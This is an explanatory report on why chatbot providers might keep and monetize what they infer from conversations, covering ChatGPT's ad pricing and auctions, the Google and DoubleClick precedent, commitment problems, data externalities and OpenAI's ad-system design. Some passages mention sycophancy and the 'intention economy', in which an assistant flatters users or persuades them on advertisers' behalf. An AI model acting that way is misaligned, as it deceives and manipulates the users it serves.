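# Economic incentives for AI providers to keep and monetize what they infer from conversations

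## What a chatbot provider can learn from a conversation and how that earns money

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its provider is the company that runs it, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini, or Anthropic for Claude. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Many of them use it for free. The models behind these services are very expensive to run, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* when OpenAI announced that it would show advertising. Subscriptions cover part of the cost, and money earned from what users type could help cover more of it.

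A lot of what chatbot users type is personal. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. A provider can also infer things that the user never typed (inferred attributes), such as an income bracket, an illness or a plan to have children. Search engines and social networks have used such guesses to sell advertising for more than two decades. Whether chatbot providers will do the same depends largely on which of their sources of income reward them for keeping the guesses.

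### From a message to a profile

Suppose a user, Ana, asks a free chatbot for help with three things one evening. She has an itchy rash inside her elbows for the third winter in a row and asks whether a pharmacy cream would help, because she can't afford a doctor this month. She takes home $2,900 a month and asks for a budget that lets her save for a rental deposit. She is also moving to Denver in March and asks which cheap neighborhoods are near a good elementary school.

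The provider stores a conversation log containing Ana's messages, the assistant's replies, and any files or voice input. The retention period is how long the provider keeps this log before deleting it or removing its link to Ana.

Inferring a user's attributes from a chat log used to be laborious, but a provider can now give the log to a language model and ask what sort of person wrote it. Zaman and Garimella did this with the histories of 1,057 users, after removing the messages in which people described themselves. The model's guesses at country and gender were well above chance, though it misclassified half of the women as men.

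Applied to Ana's evening, the exercise might come out like this:

| Attribute | Stated or inferred | Who would pay to reach her |
|---|---|---|
| Rash that returns every winter | Stated | Makers of skin creams, pharmacies |
| Chronic skin condition, probably eczema | Inferred | Drug companies, dermatology apps |
| $2,900 a month, no money for a doctor | Stated | Budgeting apps, discount shops |
| Poor health insurance or none | Inferred | Insurers, online clinics |
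| Likely to need credit soon | Inferred | Lenders |
| Move to Denver in March | Stated | Moving companies, landlords, furniture shops |
| Child of primary-school age | Inferred | Toy shops, family holiday companies |

The guess that Ana has a child may be wrong, since she could be a teacher looking for a short commute. An advertiser can tolerate such errors because it buys thousands of guesses at a time and only needs them to be right more often than random picks. For Ana, wrong and correct guesses are both awkward, especially correct ones about her health. European law treats data about health, religion, politics and sexuality as special category data, which it protects more strictly than other personal data.

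The table turns into a profile once the provider links it to Ana's account and can use it again. Users may be able to see part of their profile. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, described ChatGPT's ad settings as having one tab for the ads a user has seen and another for "interests", meaning preferences inferred from how the user reacted to ads. A related feature, memory, saves facts from past chats, so when Ana asks about hiring a van in February, the assistant can use what it saved about Denver. This is convenient, but according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, memories and recent chats may also be used to choose ads if the user has left the relevant settings on.

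In the table, "Who would pay to reach her" means paying the provider to show an ad to people like Ana. The lender does not buy a list with her name on it, and the provider keeps the profile to itself. OpenAI promises that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never chats, memories or names. That promise is also in its commercial interest, because a buyer could copy a list after paying for it once, but OpenAI can keep selling ads based on a profile that only it holds.

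Conversation data can still reach other companies through tracking software on chatbot websites. *Tracking Conversations* (Wang, 2026) examined this software and found three sites that sent plain conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a service that replays visitors' sessions for a site's owner. Fifteen sites passed the web addresses or identifiers of conversations to outside advertising, analytics or social media companies.

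### Four ways to earn from a chat

The most direct way to earn money from this information is to use it to choose ads. A contextual ad depends only on the current conversation and at most some coarse data, such as location or device. For example, Ana asks about Denver and sees an ad for a moving company. A personalized ad draws on past chats, memory or other stored data about her, so the moving company's ad can appear a week later beside a chat about something else. Only personalized ads require a profile. ChatGPT shows both kinds, and users who turn personalization off still see ads that match the current chat. OpenAI's rules bar both kinds next to conversations about personal health, so the question about the rash would carry no ad. Those rules limit where ads appear, not what the provider stores or infers about the rash.

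Providers also use chats to train their models. Chats show developers what people ask for and where the assistant fails, such as when Ana has to ask the same question three times. This earns money indirectly, because a better model attracts more customers. Training requires many stored logs but no profile, because nobody has to know which logs are Ana's. The logs can still be harmful without a profile, since Zaman and Garimella got their results from text that excluded users' descriptions of themselves.

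A provider can also use what it knows about a user to tailor the service to her, so that she stays. Memory serves this purpose and, almost by definition, requires storing information about her. It is tedious for Ana to replace an assistant that knows her budget, her skin and her moving date with one that knows nothing. She may therefore renew a subscription or, on a free plan, keep coming back and see more ads. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*, an analyst's podcast, contrasts chatbots with traditional search engines, which did their job by sending people away with one click. A chatbot keeps them while they refine the request, and each further turn provides another opportunity to show an ad and more information for choosing it. OpenAI's advertising principles, however, include a commitment not to optimize for time spent.

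Finally, the provider can earn a commission from the shop if Ana buys a mattress through the assistant. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a "Buy" button inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that merchants who run their shops on Shopify's software would be charged 4%, or $12 on a $300 mattress. The provider needs only the current chat for this, because it contains Ana's request for a mattress. OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence which products it showed. But according to Fortune (2025), one factor in choosing between merchants who sold the same product was whether they had Instant Checkout enabled, which is fairly close to the influence OpenAI denied.

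Chatbot providers' opportunities to earn commissions on purchases have since narrowed. The Keyword, a marketing news site, relayed a report that OpenAI was moving purchases out of the chat and into retailers' own apps and websites. In August, PYMNTS's *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* (2026) described retailers who wanted customers to find them through AI but wanted to keep the transactions and the resulting data on their own platforms.

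### How providers price ads

Online advertisers pay per thousand views, per click, or per conversion, which is the action the advertiser ultimately wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The three prices can be converted into one another. Say a furniture shop is willing to spend $80 on advertising per sale. If one in twenty people who click buys something, a click is worth $4 to the shop. If one in a hundred people who see the ad clicks on it, a thousand views are worth $40.

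How a shop pays for ads determines who loses money when the predictions are wrong. A shop that pays per view spends its $40 even if nobody clicks. The Keyword notes that payment per conversion moves the cost of unsuccessful ads to the platform, which then has a strong reason to predict who will buy.

OpenAI first charged ChatGPT advertisers per thousand views, at a reported $60. It introduced payment per click in May 2026. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), the company reasons that many people use ChatGPT in the middle of a decision, and that a click at that point is a meaningful sign of relevance. It recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. At $4 per click, an ad would need 15 clicks per thousand views to bring in the original $60.

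The Keyword also reported a trial of payment per conversion with selected advertisers in 2026, but OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* excludes this billing method. It says advertisers set the most they would bid for a conversion, and the system uses the predicted likelihood of a conversion to calculate an auction bid. Advertisers still pay per click or per view. In the simplest version, $80 per sale multiplied by a 5% chance of a sale gives a bid of $4 per click.

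Those predictions rely on purchase data from advertisers. The advertiser installs a pixel, a bit of code on its website that reports purchases to OpenAI, or sends the same information from its own servers. The provider can then learn what people did after they left the chat. By August 2026, most ChatGPT campaigns used per-click or outcome-optimized bidding, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

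An ad auction settles which ad appears and at what price. It takes a fraction of a second and happens anew for each opportunity to show an ad. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes the company's version as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the textbook form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click, and the highest product wins. Here are three invented bidders for the space under Ana's question about Denver:

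| Advertiser | Highest bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Bid × chance, per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving company | $4.00 | 2.0% | $80 |
| Furniture shop | $5.00 | 1.2% | $60 |
| Budgeting app | $3.00 | 1.0% | $30 |

The furniture shop bids the most per click but loses to the moving company. Because the auction is second-price, the moving company pays only enough to match the runner-up's $60 per thousand views. Its ad gets 20 clicks per thousand views, so it pays $3.00 per click, and the provider can expect $60.

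Suppose the system also uses Ana's profile, which shows that she asked in an earlier chat how to sell her bed and sofa. This raises the furniture shop's predicted chance of a click from 1.2% to 2.5% and its score to $125, so the shop wins. It pays just enough to match the moving company's score of $80, which works out at $3.20 per click. The provider now expects $80 per thousand views, a third more than without the profile.

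A better profile doesn't always raise the provider's income, though. Suppose the profile had instead raised the moving company's chance of a click from 2% to 3% and left the other advertisers' chances unchanged. The moving company would still win and still have to match only $60, now spread over 30 clicks, so it would pay $2.00 per click. The provider's income would not change. The moving company would keep the whole gain, at least until cheaper clicks led it or its rivals to bid more. In this kind of auction, the runner-up's score determines the provider's income, so better knowledge of Ana raises that income immediately only if it raises the runner-up's score.

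Stored profiles may matter more in chats that have nothing to do with buying. If Ana asks for help with a birthday poem, a system that chooses ads based only on the current chat has little to go on, and advertisers may not bid much. Mobile Dev Memo argues that in such chats a chatbot can use stored behavior and data from advertisers, much as a social media feed does, while a chat with a clear commercial purpose can provide enough information to target ads by itself. If this is right, the incentive to keep profiles comes mostly from chats about things like poems and homework, and much less from chats about purchases.

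### Where opinions divide

People hold three main positions on what providers will or should do. The first is that providers will mine chats for advertising, as search and social media companies mined earlier data, whatever they promise at the start. The second, held by OpenAI, is that advertising can pay for free access while staying separate from the answers and leaving users in control of personalization. The third is that an assistant people confide in should carry no advertising.

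They disagree first on facts about the data. If Ana's chats reveal little that her search history would not, there is not much new to worry about. If a contextual ad earns nearly as much as a personalized one, a provider can promise not to use her profile and lose little revenue by keeping that promise. It also matters what providers store, for how long, and what the law in Europe, the United States and elsewhere allows them to do with it.

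The remaining disagreement is about the assistant itself. OpenAI promises that advertising has no influence on what ChatGPT says, a principle called answer independence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy first if its maker trained it to bring in advertising revenue, and whether a model can reliably tell which topics are sensitive. Money can also affect the answers without any advertiser, because every provider gains when people use its product often and for long. An assistant that flatters its users and agrees with them at the expense of accuracy, a tendency known as sycophancy, may keep them coming back, and a subscription business could profit from that as well as one that sells ads.

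## The case that chats will be mined as search and social media data were

Critics who expect providers to mine chats for advertising argue mostly from precedent. Google and Facebook also began by promising restraint, but over the years both linked more of their user data to people's names. The critics expect chatbot providers, which hold more intimate material, to face the same pressures.

Much of their vocabulary comes from Shoshana Zuboff, the scholar best known for the term "surveillance capitalism". *The goal is to automate us* (2019) quotes her definition, in which companies treat human experience as free raw material and turn it into data about behavior. They use some of the data to improve their service. They use the rest, which Zuboff calls behavioral surplus, to predict what people will do "now, soon, and later", and they sell those predictions to other businesses. Ana's assistant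 has to know about Denver to answer her question about neighborhoods, but it doesn't need the guess that she will soon want credit, so that guess is surplus in Zuboff's terms.

Zuboff said in MediaWell's *The Surveillance Economy IRL* that Google's extra data sat in its logs at first and that the company found a use for it later. If she is right, what a company does with stored data today is a poor guide to what it will do with the same data in five years. But her distinction between service and surplus data is harder to apply to a chatbot, because one with memory can use the same fact, such as Ana's moving date, for both purposes.

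### What Google and Facebook promised

Google's first ads were matched to the search and needed no profile of the user. Its sales staff began selling sponsored spots above the search results in August 2000. In October it opened AdWords, a self-service system with about 350 advertisers at launch, according to Search Engine Land. Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000) described the new ads as text-only sponsored links to the right of the results, at $10 to $15 per thousand views. Advertisers picked keywords, and their ads appeared when somebody searched for them. In February 2002, Google (2002) announced a version of AdWords in which advertisers paid only for clicks.

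The browsing records came from DoubleClick, an advertising network that tracked people from website to website. According to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*, DoubleClick bought a data broker in 1999 that held people's names, addresses and offline interests. Privacy advocates protested that DoubleClick could now put names to its browsing records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, investigated, and DoubleClick sold the broker at a loss.

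Google bought DoubleClick in 2007. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that privacy would be the "number one priority" in any new kind of advertising, and DoubleClick's privacy policy limited targeting to information that did not identify anyone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the FTC to block the purchase. EPIC warned that Google would eventually link its own data with DoubleClick's, whatever it said at the time, according to the group's *Google "Quietly" Changes Privacy Policy, Matches Tracking Data and User ID* (2016). The FTC approved the merger without conditions.

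The separation lasted about nine years. In 2012 Google began sharing user data between its services, such as Gmail and search, but left DoubleClick out. Google's *Privacy Policy* (2015) still promised not to combine DoubleClick's cookie data with information that identified a user "unless we have your opt-in consent". Google's *Privacy Policy* (2016), dated 28 June, dropped that sentence and said that, depending on account settings, a user's activity on other sites and apps "may be associated with your personal information" to improve Google's services and ads.

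Google technically kept its promise to existing users but dropped it for people who opened accounts later. MarTech's *ProPublica slams Google for opt-in targeting changes that happened in June* defended the company, arguing that the new setting was off until users turned it on and that European regulators had long wanted that kind of choice. ProPublica agreed that Google asked existing users first, although under the unrevealing title "Some new features for your Google account", but found that the setting was on by default for new accounts.

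According to MarTech's article, Google wanted better targeting to compete with Facebook. This motive supports the critics' case more than Google's, because a company may loosen its rules to match a rival's without changing its views on privacy. OpenAI competes with both Google and Facebook for advertising money.

Facebook had gone further in 2014, when it announced that it would track its users by name on any website with a "Like" or "Share" button, even if they never clicked the button. In its early days the company had promised users that they would control their data and be able to vote on its policies, but it did not keep that promise for long.

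Google has kept some promises. It still labels its search ads, and its 2016 policy kept its 2015 pledge not to link cookies to sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health when tailoring ads. Two policies a year apart are thin evidence, but they suggest that a company finds it easier to drop a promise about how it combines data, which few people notice, than a promise not to target ads at sick people. OpenAI has made both kinds of promise.

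### From attention to intention

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, think chatbots will extend this history into something new. In a December 2024 paper, they call it the "intention economy", in contrast to the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's limited time and sell it to advertisers. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), a post on an economist's blog, quotes their main example. An advertiser can already buy a moment of someone's attention now, or space on a billboard next month. With a language model, it could also bid on something the person may do later. If a user mentions feeling overworked, the assistant might offer to book the cinema ticket they had "talked about". An advertiser would have paid for this offer, and the model would word it to suit the user's vocabulary, politics and taste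 for flattery.

This differs from an ordinary targeted ad because the advertiser buys access to a user's plan before the user has settled on it, and the assistant does the persuading through its own replies. Chaudhary and Penn worry about this most when the plan is serious, such as whom to vote for.

Chaudhary and Penn's evidence that companies are heading this way is suggestive at best. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper lists a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI asked for data expressing "human intention", a Shopify director's remark that chatbots would "explicitly get the user's intent", a Meta dataset for understanding intent, and Apple's tools for predicting which action a user might want from an app. An assistant has to work out what people want before it can help them, so all of these would exist even if nobody planned to sell intentions. Chaudhary and Penn themselves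 wrote that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality". The Conversable Economist blogger was only partly persuaded that it was new, and pointed out that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* had described the manipulation of people's wants in 1957.

Roughly half of the cinema example is now possible. ChatGPT can choose an ad using something a user said in an earlier chat, but OpenAI's ads appear apart from the answers, and the assistant does not make the pitch. *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects*, an essay from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, goes further and describes a still speculative market in the questions people are about to ask, with their uncertainties "packaged as derivatives".

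### Why Battelle and Hitzig distrust the promises

John Battelle, a writer on the internet industry, published *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026) on 22 April, the day after marketers could first buy ChatGPT ads by the click. Per-click pricing lets a marketer compare a dollar spent on ChatGPT with a dollar spent on Google, Instagram or Amazon. If ChatGPT's ads do worse, he argues, OpenAI will have "no choice but to modify its products" until they do better, and it can draw on the information people type into ChatGPT to do so. OpenAI has also told investors to expect an advertising business of $100 billion within four years, which adds to the pressure to make its ads competitive.

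The timing fits his argument. Google introduced per-click pricing sixteen months after it launched AdWords, while OpenAI did so about ten weeks after it began testing ads on 9 February 2026, a date given by CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy. CIPPIC describes the advertiser as a "second customer", and as the one with the real money.

Battelle is less convincing in arguing that providers will inevitably mine old chats. Per-click pricing rewards accurate prediction, but stored chats are only one way to achieve it. A provider can also improve its ads by reading the current conversation more closely, attracting more advertisers so that more of them suit any given chat, or learning from the purchases that advertisers report.

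Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, working on how the company built and priced its models, and resigned on the day the ad test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports at length. She accepts that models are expensive to run and does not object to advertising as such. But she argues that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda", and that this has created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* quotes her warning that advertising based on this archive could manipulate people in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

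Users wrote much of that archive before ChatGPT had any ads. Ana can be more careful from now on, but she wrote her 2024 chats when ChatGPT earned nothing from advertisers.

Hitzig expects OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's principles. She expects later ads to break them because a growing advertising business will give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether voluntary safeguards can hold once advertising becomes central to the business.

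### How breaking a promise can pay

Economists call this a commitment problem. Everyone can see in advance that a promise worth making now may later not be worth keeping. A small invented example shows how it works.

A hundred people are choosing between two free assistants. The provider's is slightly better, but the rival never uses profiles. The provider earns $10 per user per year from contextual ads or $15 from personalized ads. Each user dislikes being profiled about as much as losing $6 a year, which outweighs the difference in quality. In the first year, nobody is attached to either assistant. By the second, the provider's assistant has built up a memory of each user, and each would dislike the trouble of switching to the rival as much as losing $20.

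| What the provider does | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses profiles openly from the start | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Promises not to, and keeps the promise | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Promises not to, and breaks the promise in year two | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |

If the provider uses profiles openly, every user picks the rival, so it attracts users by promising not to use them. When it breaks the promise in year two, users complain but stay, because the annoyance costs them $6 and switching would cost them $20. The promise may have been sincere in year one. A manager in year two, perhaps a new one, only has to compare the $1,500 from breaking it with the $1,000 from keeping it.

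Some users would leave, but the provider still earns more by breaking the promise as long as at least 67 of the hundred stay. Gizmodo cites a survey by Forrester, a market research firm, in which 83% of respondents said they would keep using free ChatGPT despite ads. If 83 users stayed, the provider would earn $1,245. But the survey asked about ads in general, and people may react more strongly to a broken promise about their private conversations.

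Growth, by contrast, gives a provider a reason to keep its promise. Suppose another hundred people are choosing an assistant in year two and will avoid a provider that has just broken its word. Keeping the promise would then earn $2,000 and breaking it $1,500. Breaking it becomes more profitable again once there are fewer than fifty newcomers. By this logic, a promise is safest while a service is growing quickly, and ChatGPT already has so many users that it can't keep up its early growth forever.

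Users who foresee this will not believe the promise. They will choose the rival in year one, and the provider will earn nothing even if it intended to keep its word. The provider would therefore gain from being bound by its promise. If a court would fine it more than $500 for breaking the promise, users can believe it and the provider earns its $2,000. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) reaches a similar result in a formal model of a buyer and a seller. The seller can be better off when a law such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation lets it commit credibly to privacy, or when an audit reveals its past behavior.

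Hitzig's three remedies can all be read as ways to limit what the provider can do. She suggests using profits from one service or group of customers to pay for another, so that the provider doesn't need advertising money from free users. Failing that, she wants real oversight, "not a blog post of principles". Her third idea is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to them, so that the manager in year two could not use their profiles without its consent. Gizmodo is skeptical about oversight, because Meta set up an Oversight Board and then "routinely ignored and flouted it". In the example, a board that can only complain would not change the $1,500.

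*How Good Are Privacy Guarantees*, another theoretical paper, studies platforms that pool their users' data for purposes such as product development. When users value the pooled data more, the platform can weaken its privacy guarantees without losing users. In the paper's model, it weakens them so much that users end up worse off than before. Something similar could happen with chatbots, since they improve with other people's chats.

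### How one user's data reveal another's

Telling the assistant less may protect Ana less than she expects. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains that when people share data, they also reveal something about everyone who resembles them. Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality.

The paper opens with an example of one platform and two users. The dollar amounts here are added for illustration. Ben is a lot like Ana, and the platform would pay $10 to know everything relevant about either of them. Ben values his privacy at $5, while Ana values hers at $30. Ben sells his data because the platform will pay more than $5.

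Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.9. Ben's data then remove 81% of the platform's uncertainty about Ana (0.9 squared, if uncertainty means the expected squared error of its guess). She has lost about $24 worth of privacy without sharing anything or being paid. She has only $5.70 worth left to protect, so she will sell her own data for that amount. The platform will pay this because Ana's data also reveal information about Ben, which lowers his price from $5 to 95 cents. In total, the platform pays $6.65 for information that is worth $20 to it and costs the two users $35.

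In this example, Ana cares a great deal about privacy but still sells her data cheaply because she has little privacy left to protect. People's readiness to hand over data for almost nothing is therefore not a reliable sign that they hardly care about privacy, though economists have often taken it as one. The 83% who would put up with ads in ChatGPT may also care about privacy.

Some of these trades are good. If Ana valued her privacy at less than $10, the platform would gain more than the two users lost. The harm comes when people who badly need privacy resemble people who don't. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not correct the low price and may leave people worse off. They suggest taxing data transactions, or having a third party process each user's data to remove what it reveals about others. Bonatti, an economist at MIT, adds that platforms use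 what they learn to match people with suitable products, which benefits users. They also use it to give advertisers more market power, which may not benefit users.

The model is simpler than a chatbot because it reduces each person to a single number and assumes that the platform knows how closely people resemble each other. But a language model's guesses do depend on what other people have written. It can guess that Ana's itchy elbows may be eczema because many others have described the same rash and named it.

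### What the case assumes

The critics' argument depends on profiles being worth much more than the current chat. If personalized ads earned $10.50 per user in the two-year example instead of $15, the provider would lose money by breaking its promise once five of its hundred users left. In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT* (Heath, 2026), Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products when the ads began, said ChatGPT's ads would look much more like Google's, which respond to what people are looking for, than like the Facebook system she had helped build. She also said that ads would "probably forever" bring in only a minority of OpenAI's revenue. Google's history supports both sides, because it built a very large business on search words while keeping DoubleClick's data separate, but later joined the two anyway.

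The argument also depends on leaving being hard. The $20 of trouble in the example is made up, and the real figure depends on how much of an assistant's usefulness comes from its memory and whether users can take that memory with them. If Ana could move her assistant's memory to another assistant in a few minutes, $6 of annoyance would be enough to make her leave.

Finally, the argument assumes that the law will not hold providers to their privacy promises. DoubleClick's history offers evidence on both sides. After an FTC investigation, the company sold the data broker whose records could have linked its browsing data to people's names. But in 2007 the FTC let Google buy DoubleClick without conditions, and nine years later Google had to add only a sentence to its privacy policy before it could link that kind of data to names.

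## The case for advertising kept apart from answers

OpenAI agrees with critics such as Hitzig that people use ChatGPT for important and personal matters. But it argues that ads can pay for free access without changing the answers, as long as advertisers never see the chats and users can turn personalization off. It announced its plans on January 16, 2026. Two days earlier, Goldman noted, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in Gemini. The first ads appeared in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription.

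Keeping ChatGPT's free and Go plans fast and reliable takes a lot of infrastructure, which ads help pay for, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone like Ana, who can't afford a doctor this month, probably won't pay for a better plan either. If ads cover part of the cost of serving her, she gets a better assistant than OpenAI would otherwise give her for free. On the free plan, she can switch ads off in exchange for fewer messages and the loss of some tools, such as image generation.

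This shows that ads can support free access, but not that they are the only way to do so. Hitzig's suggestion of using profits from one group of customers to pay for another is already part of OpenAI's business, since the company describes advertising as a source of income alongside subscriptions and sales to businesses.

OpenAI has published five principles for its ads. The first is that advertising should serve its mission of making AI widely accessible. The second, answer independence, matters most to OpenAI's case. The third keeps conversations private from advertisers and rules out selling user data. The fourth gives users control over personalization and ensures they always have a way to avoid ads. The fifth puts trust ahead of revenue and rules out optimizing for time spent.

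OpenAI also thinks ads can be useful in themselves. Someone comparing moving companies may be glad to hear of another one. The company also has a financial reason to protect the answers, because people who suspected that a recommendation was paid for would stop asking for recommendations, leaving fewer good places for ads. A newspaper that keeps its advertising department away from its reporters does so for much the same reason.

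### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's engineers described the ad system in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, dated October 21, 2026 on the company's *Engineering* news page. The steps below follow EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Ana's move to Denver is an invented example.

Ana asks in February what size of van she needs for a bed, a sofa and twenty boxes. While one system writes the answer, another looks for an ad. The ad system first turns the conversation into search queries, which might be "van hire Denver" or "long-distance movers". Advertisers can't see these queries. Southern (2026) reported in late November that OpenAI had no plans to tell advertisers which prompts their ads appeared with, in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

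The system also turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The first measures how much a text is about moving house, and the second measures how much it is about cooking. Ana's chat gets (0.9, 0.1), a moving company's ad gets (0.8, 0.2), and an ad for meal kits gets (0.1, 0.9). One common way to compare two texts is to multiply their first numbers, multiply their second numbers, and add the results. Compared with Ana's chat, the moving company's ad scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the meal kit ad scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

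Comparing every chat with every ad this way would be slow, so the system uses an approximate index, which checks only the ads most likely to be close matches. It may occasionally miss a good one.

In a separate step, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job reads the chat and selects candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as interpreting what a user wants over several turns, which a chatbot can do better than a keyword system. If Ana adds that her brother is lending her his van, a keyword search for "van hire" still returns van hire companies, but a model that has processed the whole conversation can infer that she now needs boxes and a cheap hotel on the way.

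The candidates are then checked for eligibility, relevance and engagement, which presumably means how likely the user is to respond. Further filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, spread each campaign's budget over time, and remove duplicates. An auction tool, not the language model, then decides which ad wins and what it costs. A last check can still suppress the winning ad if it looks inappropriate or arrives too late. If the ad passes, it appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

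The ad services run on different models and code from the system that answers Ana, so her answer doesn't have to wait if the ad system is slow or broken. The separation also makes it more believable that ads don't influence answers. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can't see the ads that appear with its answers by default, and a user who wants to discuss one has to share it with the assistant first. Without information about which mover has paid, the model can't favor that mover for paying.

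But the separation only works in one direction. OpenAI keeps ads out of the answering system but sends the conversation, including the assistant's replies, to the ad system. The separation also doesn't limit how OpenAI trains the answering model. A company that wanted more chats about shopping could train its assistant to bring up products more often without telling it about any advertiser. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ad business, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Separating the systems isn't enough to prove a claim that broad, and whether it is true depends on how the assistant behaves.

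The design does support OpenAI's case in another way, because the language model gets most of its advantage from reading the current chat closely, which it can do even for a new user. The better it does this, the less a stored profile adds. But to nominate ads, the system has to work out what Ana needs and can afford, so it draws conclusions about her whether or not it keeps them.

### What the ad system may use

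A user's settings determine how far the ad system can look beyond the current chat. OpenAI lists these signals:

| Signal | Personalization on | Personalization off |
|---|---|---|
| What the user is discussing in the current chat | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Replies in the current chat that the assistant has personalized | Yes | No |
| Ads the user has seen, clicked or hidden, and topics drawn from ad activity | Yes | No |
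| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless switched off separately | No |

The third row is easy to overlook. Suppose Ana asks about vans without mentioning money in this chat, and the assistant, remembering her budget, replies that the cheapest one would suit someone saving for a deposit. If personalization is on, the ad system may use that reply.

Ana can also delete her ads data, which clears her ad history and topics. OpenAI stops using them immediately and removes them from its servers within 30 days. This doesn't delete her chats, so if she leaves past chats switched on, the system could still infer the same interests from them. She can keep a conversation separate from ads by using a Temporary Chat, which shows no ads and doesn't use or add to memory.

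A provider can't keep all its promises to users simply by knowing less about them, because some protections require it to infer something. For example, OpenAI does not show ads to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. When it can't rely on a user's stated age, it predicts their age from signs such as when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI therefore infers at least one attribute from people's chats to keep an advertising promise, though few parents would object.

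OpenAI's controls let people in most of the world choose between contextual and personalized ads, but the company did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

### Private from advertisers, but used for ads

OpenAI promises that advertisers do not see users' chats, but it openly says that it uses chats to choose ads. Even its least personalized ads depend on the current conversation. A user who reads that conversations stay private from advertisers may easily assume that OpenAI does not use them to choose ads either.

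The day after the test began, Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, summed up OpenAI's pledges as a promise not to sell users' data but to "lease it in aggregate and target you personally". "Lease" is a little unfair, because advertisers never hold the data and instead pay OpenAI to use it on their behalf. But he is right that a promise not to sell data doesn't limit how closely OpenAI may target its ads.

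The first promise is still worth having. On much of the web, a site that wants to fill an ad space sends details about the page and the visitor to many possible bidders, including those that lose. OpenAI also works with outside advertising companies, but The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers use the two firms' software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, while OpenAI's own system keeps control. Under that arrangement, the bidders don't need to receive Ana's chat.

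An advertiser can still learn something about Ana if she clicks. Advertisers can give a group of ads "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant, and can add tracking labels to the links. A moving company could create one group with the hint "moving with school-age children" and another with the hint "moving alone", each with its own link. If Ana clicks an ad from the first group and enters her name in a form for a quote, the company has her name and can infer that she probably has a child, without OpenAI telling it anything.

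OpenAI warns advertisers that hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular kind of conversation. A click reveals less when the matching is vague. In February OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting, which would make this trick less useful for rare or embarrassing traits.

### Meta's simpler version

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defends its use of chats more plainly. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, the company announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. The change took effect on December 16, 2025. In Meta's example, it may learn from a chat about hiking that the user is interested in hiking, just as it would from a "like" on a hiking page, and then show the user hiking groups, friends'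 posts about trails, or ads for boots.

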